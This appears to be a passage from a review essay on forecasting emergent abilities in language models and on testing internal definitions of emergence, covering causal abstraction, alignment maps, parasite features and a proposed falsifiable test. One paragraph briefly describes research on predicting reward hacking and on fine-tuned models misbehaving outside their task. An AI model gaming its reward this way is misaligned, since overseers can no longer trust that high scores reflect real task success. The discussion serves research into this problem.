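They did this for 26 composite tasks in nine models. Depending on the model, the average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, and the average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points. R² is the squared correlation here, so it can be high when the predicted curve has the right shape but the wrong height. If accuracy rises from 0% to 40% to 80% and the prediction is 0%, 20% and 40%, R² is a perfect 1, but the average error is 20 points.

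When Liu and colleagues predicted from simple tasks alone, the error rose for every model, from an average of about 11 points to 24. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from other composite tasks. For example, the curve for translating Spanish into English in capitals probably predicts the curve for French well. A person could choose that comparison from the task descriptions alone, but the team doesn't test its method against this simpler approach.

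Their formula can't forecast later accuracy, because it needs the accuracy on other tasks at time t to predict accuracy on the hidden task at the same time. The vectors also come only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so the model must already be able to do the task at least occasionally. The team left out tasks on which accuracy hardly changed, mostly those that involved spelling a word backwards, which the models usually failed throughout training. The method was therefore never tested on predicting that an ability would fail to appear. It could still save developers from testing every checkpoint on every task.

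### Forecasts for larger models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, forecast what stronger models will do, without examining any model's internals. They *fine-tune* models, which means training them further on examples of a particular task. After fine-tuning, a model can often do a task that it failed when given only a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data brings out the ability in still weaker models.

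They describe the score on a task as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, B is the score before that, and A is the slope. They then model how the threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k (log D)^α + C.

Suppose the threshold is a loss of 2.3 with 5,000 examples, 2.2 with 1,000 and 2.1 with 200. Each fivefold cut in examples lowers the threshold by 0.1, so a model that gets only eight examples in its prompt should need a loss of about 1.9. Researchers can make this forecast before any model has reached that loss.

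Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and grammar. They made their predictions from checkpoints that were still too weak to do the tasks from a prompt. All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 nats of the true ones, and in some cases the method worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute.

An error of 0.1 nats can still correspond to a large difference in compute. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, reducing it from 2.0 to 1.9 takes about 2.8 times as much compute. The method also needs suitable fine-tuning examples and an ability that fine-tuning can bring out in a weak model. Snell and colleagues chose benchmarks on which stronger models had already succeeded. This let them check their forecasts, but they were not predicting abilities that nobody had yet seen.

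*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) defines thresholds by pretraining loss instead of model size, because models of different sizes tend to perform similarly when their loss is the same. Once one model has crossed a threshold, its loss at that point can help forecast when similar models will cross it. Loss alone doesn't show where the threshold is before any model has reached it, but fine-tuning can help locate it.

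Some newer methods forecast other kinds of behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Jones and colleagues that uses a small sample of queries to estimate the risk of rare harmful answers across up to a thousand times as many. They also describe a 2026 method by Abahana and colleagues for predicting reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards by exploiting flaws in how they are calculated. The second method uses signals such as the diversity of the model's outputs and how far its behaviour has drifted. Given one case that leads to reward hacking and one that doesn't, it rates the first as riskier 82% of the time.

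Barez and colleagues report that activation features associated with a persona can also predict whether a fine-tuned model will misbehave far outside the task it was trained on. But none of these studies compares an internal measure with pretraining loss or small-model fine-tuning on the same ability, so they don't show that an internal measure predicts better than either.

### Why advance warning is difficult

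According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective. Researchers usually study a finished mechanism and then look for it in earlier checkpoints, as they did with the progress measures for modular addition. A study that works backwards from a known jump could easily miss false alarms. Suppose a signal appears before every real jump, but also at 5% of the checkpoints where no jump follows. In a run with 100 checkpoints and one jump, it would give about five false alarms and one correct warning.

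The components that carry out an algorithm may also change during training while the algorithm itself persists, as in work cited by Barez and colleagues. A monitor that tracked particular attention heads could then stop detecting the algorithm.

Because runs vary randomly, a forecast made before training can only be a probability. If 60% of otherwise identical runs gain an ability, the best forecast is 60%. Its average Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Training settings can't improve this forecast because all the runs share them. A better forecast has to use something that differs between runs, such as early scores or internal structure. Internal signs may therefore be most valuable for predicting which of several similar runs will succeed.

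Researchers also need checkpoints from the right part of training. Aoyama and colleagues found that Pythia was the only public model family with checkpoints early enough to study how induction heads form. The first OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, when the heads have probably already formed. Developers of the most capable models seldom release any intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders usually can't test a warning sign on those models.

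### A fair forecasting test

In a fair test, researchers would choose the ability, the prompts, the internal measure and the passing score before seeing any results. To test forecasts within a run, they could train several dozen networks that differed only in their random seed and pause them after 20% of training. They would record the probability that each network would eventually pass, then finish the training and calculate the Brier score of these forecasts. The ability would have to be one that only some runs gain, so that the test could detect false alarms.

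A baseline forecast should use only the losses and outputs of the same checkpoints, including continuous scores. Researchers could then add the internal measure and see whether the forecast improves. For another run of the same size, the baseline would be how often and when the ability typically appeared in earlier runs. For a larger model, the baseline would be a forecast based on pretraining loss and fine-tuned small models, with the same compute budget as the internal method.

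The test should also report how early each warning came and how many abilities appeared without one. Some errors do more harm than others. Barez and colleagues describe earlier work on forecasting whether a model will memorise a particular text, which prioritised avoiding missed cases. In that setting, a false alarm wastes a trial run that uses little compute, whereas a missed case means training a full model that leaks the text.

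A developer could run such a test without publishing a model's full training history. It could give outside researchers the early checkpoints, collect their forecasts, and report how the later checkpoints performed.

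## Is an internal definition testable, or does it only redescribe learning?

Every network that succeeds at a task contains some internal structure that explains its success. If any such structure were enough to make an ability emergent, every learned ability would be emergent, and "emergent" would mean no more than "learned". Krakauer and colleagues partly agree, since they think familiar ideas such as learning, inference and compression adequately describe most of what researchers have called emergence in language models.

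Requiring a macro variable that screens off detail doesn't answer this charge by itself, because every network has such a variable: the answer it is about to give. In the network that memorised 810,000 sums, the activations determine that answer. It has only 1,799 possible values, and someone who knows it needs no other detail to predict the output. An internal criterion is therefore informative only if it excludes variables that merely restate the output and some successful networks then fail it.

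### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what makes a physical system a computer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an early view, from the 1960s, that a system runs a program if its physical states can be mapped to the program's states so that the two change in step. "Triviality arguments" then convinced many philosophers that they needed stricter criteria.

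Geiger and his co-authors propose *causal abstraction*, which requires the match to survive interventions. Changing the system and then translating the result into the program's terms should give the same outcome as translating the change first and then running the program:

τ(result of L after change i) = result of H after change ω(i),

where L is the detailed system, H is the program, τ translates states and ω translates changes. Swapping in the carry from 128 + 345, for example, should make a network that adds by carrying answer 478 to 123 + 345. The share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

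The carry may be spread over many activations, so the researcher first needs an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rearranges the activations so that a few numbers hold the carry. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this map can be any reversible function, any algorithm matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
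- Different inputs always produce different activations.
- Every layer can lead to every output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The first four are fairly mild. An unrestricted map can use the differences between activations to identify the inputs, and then pair each swap with an activation that happens to produce the algorithm's answer. The network can then appear to implement the algorithm when the map is doing the computation.

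Experiments showed that such maps can succeed even when the network can't do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, Kristi gives something away, and the model has to name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but a complex map gave near-perfect results at every checkpoint they tested, including the untrained one. Under an internal criterion that allowed such maps, the ability would count as having emerged before training began.

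One remedy is to restrict the map, for instance by requiring it to be linear. Linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter model's performance much more closely and approached a perfect match only when training was complete. But some networks encode information nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss it. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively more convincing but say they can't formally justify that preference.

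Another remedy is to test the map on new cases that differ in kind from those used to fit it. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from the sentences used to fit the map. Ordinary held-out examples were not strict enough, because the maps often worked on those.

### When a linear map misleads

Even these precautions may not be enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes linear maps that join two unrelated directions in a network, one that distinguishes inputs and one that changes the output. Suppose one activation is 3 when the subject of a sentence is a woman and −3 when it is a man, but no later part of the network uses this activation. A second activation controls the verb, producing "is" when negative and "are" when positive. The two activations are −3 and −1 for "the man next to the counter", and 3 and −1 for "the woman next to the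 counter".

A map can treat the diagonal between these two activations as a single variable. Copying that variable from the second sentence into the first adds 3 to both activations, so the verb activation goes from −1 to 2 and the model produces "are". The swap makes it look as though the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, which is false of both English and this model.

The team found such parasite features in real language models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Addition is close to the carrying example, so a successful swap of the carry would be weaker evidence than it seems. Researchers would also need to check that the model uses the information when nobody intervenes. If they erase the activation for gender alone and the verbs stay the same, the apparent link probably came from the map,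 although another part of the network could also serve the same function.

### Does the macro variable have to be unique?

A network could compute exclusive-or by working out "at least one" and "both" and combining them into "at least one but not both". It could instead look for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These algorithms always give the same answers but have different internal variables.

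Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on this task and searched it exhaustively. They found 85 sub-networks that could do the task perfectly alone. On average, each had 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

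No network had only one interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

This task is an extreme case, however. Two bits have only four combinations, so few observations could rule out a wrong interpretation, and an algorithm is hardly shorter than a table with four rows. A network trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, although the number stopped falling after about four gates. Yet the problem doesn't seem to be limited to exclusive-or. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the final few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

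Under an internal definition, an ability is emergent if at least one suitable macro variable exists, and there may be several. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which are based on different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If two compact descriptions of a network both pass the test, the ability counts as emergent under either.

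Uniqueness matters more for specific claims, such as the claim that a model adds by carrying. It also matters for determining when emergence occurred, if two candidate variables formed at different checkpoints. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is.

Thousands of successful interpretations also suggest that the standard may be too low. Researchers can raise it by looking for inputs or interventions on which the interpretations disagree. The addition of long numbers allows many more of these tests than exclusive-or, which allows few. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that an explanation should account for the parts of the network it leaves out, which is close to the screening-off requirement.

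### When compression and synergy disagree

Ten units that all hold the same unchanging bit are highly compressible, because one bit describes them all, but they have no synergy. Riedl and Rosas note more generally that cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can provide only redundant information. The same system therefore counts as emergent by the compression criterion but not by the synergy criterion.

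They can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a coin toss sets the answer for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten bits. A single bit reveals almost nothing about the answer, but all ten determine it, so nearly all the information is synergistic. But the rule usually has no description much shorter than the full table of answers.

| Ten units | Short description? | Synergy? |
|---|---|---|
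| All hold the same unchanging bit | Yes | No |
| Random bits whose parity is conserved | Yes | Yes |
| Random bits that select an answer from a random table | No | Yes |
| Each keeps its own unrelated bit | No | No, though the minimum rule reports some |

Three of these four systems meet at least one criterion. A researcher who chose among the criteria after seeing the results would rarely have to conclude that a network showed no emergence.

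Requiring both compression and synergy would be a mistake, because copying a useful variable can make a network more reliable. If ten units store the same bit and one fails, the other nine still hold it. It would be odd for an ability to stop being emergent because the network had a backup of the variable behind it. The 2025 definition requires compact variables, so compression is its relevant criterion, and researchers can report synergy separately.

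### Can a trained ability be emergent at all?

A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed. This property comes from how its atoms interact, not from design, learning or selection. Krakauer and colleagues contrast it with engineered systems. These also have to screen off microscopic details to work, but because they were designed or trained to behave as they do, people rarely call them emergent.

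This contrast can't be a strict rule, because Krakauer and colleagues also list examples of emergence in systems that evolved or learned, including filters in the visual system and a kind of neural memory that corrects errors. So training a network only on modular addition doesn't by itself rule out an emergent ability. Training rewards right answers but doesn't specify the method, and the method still has to be compact for the ability to count as emergent.

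The philosopher Vladimír Havlík wants a broader definition, based on how networks transform information internally. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), he rejects definitions based on the difference between small and large models. He points out that if developers had only ever built large models, nobody could apply such a definition, but the models' abilities would still exist and have causes.

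Havlík draws on Mark Bedau's idea of *weak emergence*, in which the only way to derive a system's large-scale state from its underlying rules is to simulate it. Bedau's example is cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Often you can't find out what a grid will look like after a thousand steps without running every step. Training is the equivalent of simulation for a neural network, since nobody can calculate from the behaviour of single neurons which abilities the finished model will have. Havlík also cites a 2021 finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect a network as much as giving every weight a new random value.

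Havlík's account makes a good case that large networks are complex systems, but it doesn't distinguish emergent abilities from learned ones. Nobody could calculate the finished weights of a network that memorises a table either, so its ability would also count as emergent. The objection that "emergent" only means "learned" is therefore a bigger problem for Havlík's account than for the 2025 definition.

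His criterion is also hard to test, because a researcher would have to show that no shortcut exists, and failing to find one doesn't prove that. Researchers have found shortcuts in small networks. For example, Barak and colleagues derived the long plateau in an idealised parity network from its training rule, without simulating the network.

The sensitivity to tiny changes may even be a reason to look for a macro variable. Runs with different random seeds end up with different weights, yet Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads form at similar times in them. Many of the details that vary between runs therefore don't seem to matter to this large-scale result, which makes the ability more predictable than Havlík's account suggests.

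Havlík also argues that a mechanistic explanation wouldn't make an ability any less emergent. The 2025 definition is consistent with this view, since it relies on such explanations as evidence.

### A test that could fail

A claim of emergence is testable only if some possible results would lead researchers to withdraw it. Suppose they think a language model adds by carrying. Before examining the model, they should name the variable they expect, the type of map they will use to find it, and the amount of error they will accept. The variable has to be a step towards the answer, not the answer itself, and the rule for getting from it to the answer has to be much shorter than a list of answers.

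Next, they check that the variable screens off detail. Recording the model's activations is not enough. The carry and the two tens digits determine the correct tens digit of the sum, so these three values will predict that digit in any accurate network, including one that looks up its answers in a table.

The researchers have to create combinations that don't occur naturally, taking the carry and tens digits from one sum and the rest of the activations from another. If V stands for the chosen variables, H for all the activations at that layer and Y for the tens digit that the model gives, they can calculate

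leftover share = I(Y;H | V) / I(Y;H),

where I(Y;H | V) is the information that the other activations add once V is known. If all the activations provide 3.3 bits about the digit and V provides 3.0 of them, the leftover share is about 9%. In a network that uses a table, the digit should depend on the rest of the activations and hardly at all on V, so the share would be close to 100%.

They then repeat the procedure, with the same type of map, on the same model before training and on a network that has memorised the answers to a set of sums but fails on new ones. If either does about as well as the model they are testing, the result probably comes from the map, and the claim fails.

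Lastly, the variable should predict behaviour that wasn't used to find it. If the researchers disable the carry, the model should still get 123 + 345 right but answer 463 instead of 473 for 128 + 345. A different mistake, or no mistake, would be evidence against the claim. This test also helps expose parasite features, since erasing information the model doesn't use should change nothing. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that generalisation and prediction are the best setting for studying what a system computes.

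Nobody has run this exact test, but existing experiments cover many of its steps:

| Case | Macro variable | Screens off detail? | Intervention | Untrained network and lookup table | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads in small models | The token that followed last time | Mostly | Removing the heads removes the ability | Heads absent early in training; a table would be far larger | Continues random sequences |
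| OthelloGPT | The state of each square | Partly | Editing a square changes the predicted moves correctly | Probes do badly before training; unseen openings rule out a table | Legal moves on unreachable boards |
| Modular addition | Five angles | Yes | Removing the five frequencies ruins the answers | The memorising phase lacks the full circuit | Correct answers to unseen pairs |
| Synergistic middle layers | None named | Untested | Disabling the heads does more damage than disabling random heads | Pattern absent before training; no comparison with a table | No specific prediction |

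Modular addition is the clearest case where an internal definition does more than redescribe learning. After about 1,400 epochs, the network had learned every training pair but would have failed the test. After 14,000, it would have passed most of the test. The network had learned the training pairs at both points, but only its later success on them came from a compact method that also worked on new pairs.

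Naming the variable in advance is the weakest step in this case, because Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies by examining the finished network. Other researchers could now predict that a network trained from a new seed will represent numbers as angles at a few frequencies, without saying which ones. This step is easier for OthelloGPT because the rules of the game specify the board before anyone looks inside the network, but researchers still had to relabel the discs before linear probes worked well.

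The test can't yet be run on the synergistic middle layers, because a ranking of attention heads doesn't specify what the heads jointly represent. Researchers would first have to propose a variable that the heads carry together, such as whether two clues in a question agree. They could then change its value and check whether the model's answer changes as predicted.
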